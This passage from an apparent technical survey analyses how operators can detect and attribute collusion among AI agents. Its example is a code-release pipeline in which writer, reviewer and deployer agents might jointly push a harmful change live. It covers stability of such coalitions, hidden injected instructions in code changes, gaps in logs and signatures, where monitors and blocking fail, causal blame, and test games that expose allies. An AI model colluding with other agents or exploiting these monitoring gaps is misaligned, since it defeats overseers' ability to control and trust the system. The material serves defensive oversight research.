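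Suppose W, R1 and D all want a harmful change to go live at some point, while R2 and B want no harmful change ever to go live. Any outcome in which none goes live is unstable, because W, R1 and D could agree to release one. A harmful change therefore goes live in every core outcome.

If D does not care either way, W and R1 cannot force a release without D, and D has nothing to gain by joining them. The core contains an outcome in which D deploys and one in which D refuses, so it does not determine which will happen. Gutierrez and colleagues prove the general point with a similar game. An agent with no preference chooses between "up", which a second agent wants, and "down", which a third wants. The indifferent agent can form a successful coalition with either of the others, and nothing in the game determines which. They also prove that if a coalition can force all its members' goals, at least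 one member gets its goal in every core outcome, but the rest may not.

An indifferent D could be common in AI systems. A deployment agent that follows whatever instruction it received last has no stake in the result, so W may only need to ask it to cooperate. The core does not justify leaving such an agent unmonitored.

Under the core, a group also breaks away only if it can succeed against every response from the other agents, including responses that would hurt the agents making them. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore define a strong core, which ignores threats that would require an agent to give up a goal it had already achieved. More groups can then break away, so fewer outcomes are stable. An operator who relied on the ordinary core might expect a threat that nobody would carry out to deter a colluding group.

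Both versions require a lot of computation. With more than one agent, checking whether a property holds in some core outcome, or in all of them, is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time is doubly exponential. The known algorithm for the strong core takes triply exponential time. A bigger difficulty is that the operators need to know every agent's goal. If they already knew that W, R1 and D all wanted a harmful release, they could mostly decide whom to monitor without computing the core.

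*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports 2,400 episodes in which six language-model agents sorted themselves into teams to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4 (gpt-4-0125-preview), two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B Instruct, all models from 2024. In each round, the agents considered whether they would prefer another team, and one of them could move. An episode ended after 30 rounds, or earlier if no agent wanted to move, a state game theorists call Nash stability.

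| How the teams formed | Episodes that ended in a stable arrangement |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% |
| Agents asked directly for their preference | 41.8% |
| Each agent took the best immediate offer | 52.1% |
| Agents told to reason step by step | 58.4% |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% |
| Agents told to compare skills, expected results and coordination costs | 73.2% |

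The agents and the questions were the same throughout, so the prompt made a large difference. Guo and colleagues attribute much of this difference to consistency. Agents gave the same answer to a repeated comparison 64 percent of the time with the direct question and 86 percent of the time with the most detailed prompt. In one unstable episode, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same team.

These results are poor grounds for deciding which agents will collude. The agents were forming teams for an assigned task, with no overseer to evade and nothing harmful to achieve. The formula for a team's value also included a coordination cost that rose faster than the team's size, which gave small teams a built-in advantage. Guo and colleagues expect newer models to be more consistent and so to form stable teams more often, but they did not test any. The effect of the prompt does seem relevant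 to oversight. A few extra instructions raised the share of stable teams from 42 to 73 percent, so operators cannot treat frequencies measured under one prompt as probabilities under another.

*Colosseum* (2026) studies collusion in teams of language-model agents that are supposed to pursue a shared objective. In one comparison, agents that were not told to collude kept to the shared objective, and their messages looked harmless. When the prompt urged some of them to put their own group's interests first, their messages showed clearer signs of collusion. The paper also describes attempted collusion, in which agents set up to favour their own group hardly depart from the shared objective in their behaviour. A coalition's ability to achieve its aims depends partly on practical conditions.

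The unprompted agents behaved well, which is some evidence that collusion is unlikely in an ordinary run of a similar system. It is much weaker evidence about a system where someone can insert instructions, for example by hiding them in a code change that both reviewers read. In the release system, the same inserted instructions could reach W, R1, R2 and D in turn. An operator who multiplied the four agents' small, separate probabilities of misbehaviour would then greatly underestimate the chance that all four act together.

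## Checking what the agents did and who acted together

Suppose the operators find a harmful change in service and want to know which agents put it there. The record of states shows idle, pending, approved, live. W must have submitted the change and D must have deployed it, because no other agent has a choice in the idle or approved state. But a change becomes approved if R1, R2 or both approve it, and the record is the same in all three cases.

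### When a monitor can tell two joint actions apart

After each step, a monitor receives some information, such as the new state or a log entry. It can tell two joint actions apart if the information it receives differs between them. A monitor that sees only states therefore can't tell apart joint actions that lead to the same state.

The table applies this to the reviews in the state pending. "Yes–no" means that R1 approves and R2 rejects.

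| What the monitor sees | Joint actions it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| the next state | yes–yes, yes–no and no–yes |
| the next state and the number of approvals | yes–no and no–yes |
| the next state and R1's choice | yes–yes and yes–no |
| the next state and both choices | none |

A monitor that observes R1's choice can sometimes infer R2's. If R1 rejected the change and it was approved anyway, R2 must have approved it. A monitor that counts approvals and one that observes R1's choice can together identify every joint action, though neither can alone.

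The uncertainty grows with each release. If three harmful changes have gone live, the record of states fits 27 different combinations of reviews.

### Logs, signatures and identifiers

Logs help only if their entries are accurate, so the deployment service's record of a deployment is better than a report from D. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) have the monitor work out a team's plans from what it overhears, because the team's members cannot be relied on to report their state to it.

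A log entry also has to identify the right agent. If R1 and R2 share an account, the log shows how many approvals there were but not which agent gave each one. Separate accounts solve this as long as each agent can use only its own.

Digital signatures give stronger evidence because each agent signs its actions with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. But a valid signature shows only that someone used the key. If W can also use R1's key, an approval signed with it came from either R1 or W.

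Copies of one model need separate identifiers too. In the Fermat team, a log that recorded only the model's name would not have shown which of 1,000 agents took each action.

Checking some rules also requires a record of where data came from. For example, to check that D deploys only what a reviewer approved, a monitor has to know that the deployed files are the ones the reviewer saw. The log can include a fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone edits them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examines recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, including 36,700 from AgentDojo. It concludes that rules about an agent's history cannot be enforced without trustworthy records of this kind.

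### What happened, who did it and whether it was harmful

An investigation of a release involves three separate checks, and each can go wrong while the others succeed.

| Check | Evidence in the release system | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Did the action happen? | the deployment service's log | counting a deployment that failed |
| Who performed it? | the account or signature | blaming R1 for an approval that W signed with R1's key |
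| Was it harmful? | the content of the change | missing a harmful line of code |

The four-state model does not need the third check because every change W submits is harmful by assumption. Real operators have to judge whether each change is harmful, and a perfect log of who approved what does not help them do that.

Some rules are easier to check than others. Alamdari and colleagues give two examples that a company might set for an AI system. One forbids transactions above $10,000 without human authorisation, which a program can check from the amount and the authorisation record. The other requires the system to greet customers warmly, and someone or something has to judge what counts as warm. Checking whether code is harmful is usually closer to the second case.

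### Monitors that see only part of what happens

A norm is a rule that agents should follow but can break. A monitor can check a norm reliably only if breaking it never looks the same to the monitor as keeping it. Suppose a norm forbids R2 to approve harmful changes. A monitor that observes only states cannot check this norm, because a harmful change could have reached the approved state with or without R2's help. The same monitor can check a norm that makes both reviewers jointly responsible for keeping harmful changes out of the approved state. With limited logs, operators may therefore be able to enforce a rule on a group but not on its individual members.

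Monitors can also give wrong answers if they treat missing information as evidence. *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, 2025) describes a smart home with three monitors, one each for the kitchen, the tenants' movements and the laundry area. The monitor that follows the tenants has to check that the coffee machine is making coffee whenever they are awake and in the bathroom. In one example the machine was making coffee at the right time, but only the kitchen monitor could see it. An ordinary monitor treats any fact it does not see as false, so the one following the tenants reported a violation.

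A monitor designed for imperfect information has six possible verdicts instead of three. Besides "satisfied" and "violated", it can report that the missing facts make an answer impossible. The other three are provisional and differ in which final answers remain possible. In the coffee example, this monitor reported a possible violation that it could not confirm.

Catta and colleagues then let the monitors exchange facts. Sharing takes time and bandwidth, so each monitor has a limited budget and shares a fact only if it gets one in return. A coordinating program uses a version of ATL with resource limits to check whether the monitors have a joint strategy for getting the facts they need within their budgets. If such a strategy exists, the monitors share those facts for a fixed number of events and then negotiate again.

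In a test on 10,000 randomly generated formulas, monitors that shared facts verified 9,020 and standard monitors verified 5,760, with the rest undefined in each case. Catta and colleagues prove that a final verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is always correct, although the monitors may not reach a verdict when a monitor with a complete view would. The proof assumes that the shared facts are true, so operators should exclude any monitor that a suspected agent controls.

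In the release system, if one monitor sees R1's choices and another sees R2's, they can exchange this information so that both know the full joint action.

Sometimes monitoring a few agents is enough. Kaminka and Tambe (2000), in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring*, found that a simple distributed algorithm could detect every failure of teamwork, without false alarms, while monitoring only key members of a team. But they were looking for agents that had stopped cooperating with their team, which is a different problem from detecting agents that cooperate when they are not supposed to.

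### Rewarding agents when only the team's result is visible

Operators who cannot see individual actions could reward agents for the result instead. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, studies this with an economic model in which a system designer chooses the team's size and the agents' rewards but cannot observe what each agent does. The resources an agent uses rise with the square of its effort.

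Ray proves that the best team size depends on conditions such as uncertainty and the cost of resources, while the best rewards do not. A designer who can change both should therefore respond to new conditions by changing the team size.

The result still holds when a supervisor agent monitors the others. The supervisor can measure their performance more accurately by spending more on monitoring, but it is also self-interested and needs its own reward for doing so. If supervisors and workers differ in quality, pairing the best supervisors with the best workers is efficient.

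Ray acknowledges that the basic model assumes identical agents that respond to financial incentives, and leaves empirical tests to future work. The model is also about getting agents to work hard, which is a different problem from preventing harm, but it draws attention to the supervisor's own interests. In the release system, a supervisor that can cancel deployments is a sixth agent, and the operators must include it when searching for forcing and blocking coalitions.

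*Monitoring Teams*, an article in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, is about how to divide agents into groups when a monitor can see only each group's joint performance. The best groups are equal in size, and each mixes agents who find the work hard with agents who find it easy.

Group rewards can be a poor fit for the workflow. Suppose R1 and R2 both lose a reward whenever a harmful change is approved. Since one approval is enough, R1 can reject every harmful change and still lose the reward because R2 approves one. If the system required both approvals, R1 could protect the reward by reviewing carefully, but R2 might then leave the work to R1.

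### Blocking actions and preventing outcomes

Dantas and colleagues' review reports two results on monitors that intervene while an agent is working. In a study of household agents, a monitor reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent. In the study of transactions, monitoring blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. In the original studies, these figures measure quite different things.

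The first figure comes from *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which tested a simulated household agent running on gpt-4o-mini. One example rule is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to the front door to fetch a package are each safe, so a monitor that judges each action separately would detect nothing wrong until too late.

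ProbGuard instead uses 30 earlier runs of a task to estimate how likely each situation is to lead to each of the others. From these estimates, it calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or prompts it to reconsider.

| Response to danger | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
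| prompt to reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40.63 to 14.07 percent, a relative reduction of 65.37 percent, but about one run in seven was still unsafe. Prompting worked better than stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.3, with half the rate of unsafe behaviour and almost the same rate of task completion. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 nearly eliminated unsafe behaviour, but the agent completed only about a tenth of its tasks.

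A high threshold can also produce many false alarms. When Wang, Poskitt and colleagues applied the method to simulated driving, a threshold of 0.3 gave no false alarms on safe drives, but 0.5 gave false alarms on 75 percent of safe drives and 0.7 on all of them. The estimates are rough too, since by the researchers' own analysis, guaranteeing accuracy would take at least 185 runs.

The second figure comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). Its agents ran on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and handled customer requests for an airline and a shop. In one version, the agent's actions took effect immediately. In another, a verifier that knew the company's policy checked each action first and could send it back for revision. The same model acted as both agent and verifier.

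In the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking actions. But it barely reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while breaking a rule, which was 21.2 percent without the verifier and 20.9 percent with it.

The rate of safe success was below 5 percent with the verifier, but it had been only 0 to 2.6 percent without one, so the verifier did not ruin work that had previously been safe. Its main drawback was extra computation, since the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. GLM-4-9B did somewhat better on the airline tasks with the policy verifier. Its safe success rose from 0.7 to 4.7 percent, and its unsafe success fell from 28.0 to 20.7 percent.

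The 94.1 percent probably leaves out the most common violation. An audit found that GPT-OSS-20B made up customer or order identifiers in 93.7 percent of its shop episodes instead of obtaining them properly. Yet Sah and colleagues count only 157 interventions in the 345 shop episodes with the policy verifier. The verifier judged the text of a proposed action and had trouble checking where an identifier came from. The researchers recommend a program that rejects any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result.

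Even an accurate blocking rate is little evidence that the outcome was prevented. If an agent makes 17 unsafe attempts and the monitor blocks all but the last, it has blocked 94 percent of them, but the outcome still occurs. A monitor can also block every harmful action it examines and miss another route to the outcome. For example, cancelling every harmful deployment by D does not stop W and R1 if R1's credentials also allow deployment.

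To learn whether a monitor prevents an outcome, operators should compare how often the outcome occurs with and without the monitor. If they have a reliable model of the system, they can also apply the enforcement test, which covers every route in the model, including those that no agent took during the trial.

Blocking some actions can improve an agent's task performance. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that, in one case, both safety and task success improved when short programs checked each action against the database before it took effect, because the blocked actions would have corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task score from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

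Such systems need precise rules, but writing them may not take long. *Soteria* (2026) reports that turning the written policies of three benchmarks into formal rules took a few hours per benchmark, most of it spent reading the policies and checking the result.

### Who could have prevented the outcome and who caused it

After a harmful release, the operators may want to know who was responsible. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) compares two answers from earlier research. Under the first, a group is responsible if it had a strategy to prevent the outcome, and under the second, if its actions caused the outcome.

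They use a definition of cause by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The modeller writes an equation for each event that shows how it depends on other events. Some agents' actions caused an outcome if:

- the actions and the outcome both occurred
- the outcome would not have occurred if those agents had acted differently, possibly with some other events held as they actually were
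- no smaller part of those actions meets the second condition.

In the release system's equation, a harmful change goes live if W submits it, R1 or R2 approves it, and D deploys it. The table compares a release that both reviewers approved with one that only R1 approved.

| Who approved | Minimal groups that could have prevented it | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | {W}, {D} and {R1, R2} | W's submission; D's deployment; the two approvals together |
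| only R1 | {W}, {D} and {R1, R2} | W's submission; D's deployment; R1's approval |

If both reviewers approved, their two approvals together were a cause of the change going live. R1's approval alone was not a cause, because the change would still have gone live with R2's. If only R1 approved, R1's approval was a cause by itself, because the change would not have gone live without it.

The groups that could have prevented the release are the same in both cases, because they depend on the actions available, not on what anyone did. R2 belongs to one of these groups whether it approved or rejected the change, so an operator who assigned responsibility by ability alone would treat it the same either way. The record of states is also the same in both cases, so the operators cannot tell whether R2 helped to cause the release until they see the reviewers' choices.

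Kerkhove and colleagues prove that the two views agree once the behaviour of the other agents is fixed. A group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have avoided it with everyone else acting as the equations describe. R1 had no strategy that would have prevented the release regardless of what R2 did, but it had one that would have prevented it given that R2 rejected the change.

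The equations also cover how the other agents would have reacted. In the paper's example, a car with a distracted driver approaches an obstacle. A detector signals to a driving assistant, which brakes, and there is no collision. The signal and the braking each caused this outcome, because without the signal the assistant would not have braked, and without the braking the car would have hit the obstacle. The driver could also have guaranteed this outcome by braking, but did not brake, and so did not cause it.

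An agent can cause an outcome without being at fault. D's deployment caused the harmful release even if D had good reason to think the change was harmless. If an operator could have suspended D's credentials in time and the model includes that choice, the operator's failure to do so was also a cause. Assigning blame also requires finding out what each agent knew and what it was supposed to do.

### Comparing agents with a known joint strategy

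Several agents can cause an outcome without acting together. R1 and R2 might both have approved the change by mistake, and D might deploy everything that reaches it.

The strategies from the backward algorithm can be used to test whether a coalition is cooperating. In *Towards a Coalition Refinement Approach in the Strategic Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, Ferrando (2023) proposes logging each agent's actions and comparing them with the coalition's winning strategies. If a member departs from these strategies, the coalition can no longer rely on reaching its goal, and the analyst revises the assumption about who is cooperating. Ferrando has not yet implemented this method.

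The method was designed for agents that are expected to cooperate, and it is less informative about collusion. The strategy for {W, R1, D} is to submit, approve and deploy, which is also what these agents do with an ordinary change. If R1 rejects a harmful change, that is evidence it was not helping W and D at the time, but if it approves the change, it might have been helping them or might have made a mistake.

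### Finding coalitions with designed games

The operators could give the agents a game in which allies behave differently from strangers, instead of waiting for evidence. Xu, Ling and Fang develop this approach in *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (2023). One of their motivating examples is ride-hailing drivers who all go offline at once to push up prices. They assume that each agent belongs to exactly one coalition and that the members of a coalition act to maximise their total payoff.

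The basic test is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents, with the same payoffs as in Jamroga's version. The operators propose that both agents defect, then observe whether either wants to cooperate instead. Strangers have no reason to, since an agent that switches alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0, but allies can switch together and raise their total from 2 to 6.

Testing every pair of n agents would take n(n − 1)/2 games. The Iterative Grouping algorithm uses fewer by testing one agent against many others at once, with the payoffs added up. If nobody departs from the proposal, that agent has no ally among the others. If someone does, the algorithm repeatedly halves the group, keeping a half that contains an ally, until it finds one. It repeats this search until it has found all the coalitions, which takes at most n log₂ n + 3n games.

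Hardly any improvement is possible if each game gives only a yes-or-no answer. Five agents can be divided into coalitions in 52 ways, but five yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 32 cases, so no algorithm can always identify the coalitions in fewer than six games. For a large number of agents n, the minimum is close to n log₂ n games.

*Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) reduces the number of games by also observing which agents depart from the proposal. In its version of the test, one agent can give up 1 unit so that another gains 2, which is worthwhile only if the two are allies. All the agents can take part in such tests at once, so a single round narrows down every agent's possible allies.

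| Method | Most games for 5 agents | Most games for 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| test every pair | 10 | 499,500 |
| Iterative Grouping, yes-or-no answer | 26 | 12,965 |
| observe which agents depart | 4 | 11 |

The first two rows show that Iterative Grouping is useful mainly for large groups. For the release system's five agents, testing all ten pairs has a lower guaranteed maximum than Iterative Grouping does.

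Operators may not be free to design any game they like, so both papers also cover auctions in which operators can set only each bidder's minimum price. When the number of agents, n, is large, the earlier method needs about 4.16 n log₂ n auctions. The later one needs (1 + log₂ n)(1 + c) + 1 rounds, where c is the size of the largest coalition. With 1,000 agents and no coalition larger than three, that is about 45 rounds. Xu and colleagues tested the earlier method in auction experiments, and the results agreed with their theory.

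The counts from games depend on the agents being rational, and language-model agents often are not. A model might cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because training has made it cooperative, and the test would then identify strangers as allies. In Albayaydh and Zhao's auction trials, one model exactly followed the best strategy only 3.3 percent of the time.

Testing many agents at once makes mistakes more serious. If each of the 999 Fermat helpers had a 1 percent chance of departing from the proposal by accident, at least one would almost certainly do so in a test of all of them. The yes-or-no method would then report an ally that did not exist. Operators could repeat each test and compare the results with those from agents known to be unconnected, but this would take more games, and the published limits would no longer apply.

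The method also relies on the assumption that allies maximise their total payoff, so it could miss groups that cooperate for other reasons, even if every agent were perfectly rational. W, R1 and D might all want a harmful change to go live without caring about one another's payoffs in a test game. Or D might help anyone who asks, and so belong to no fixed coalition.
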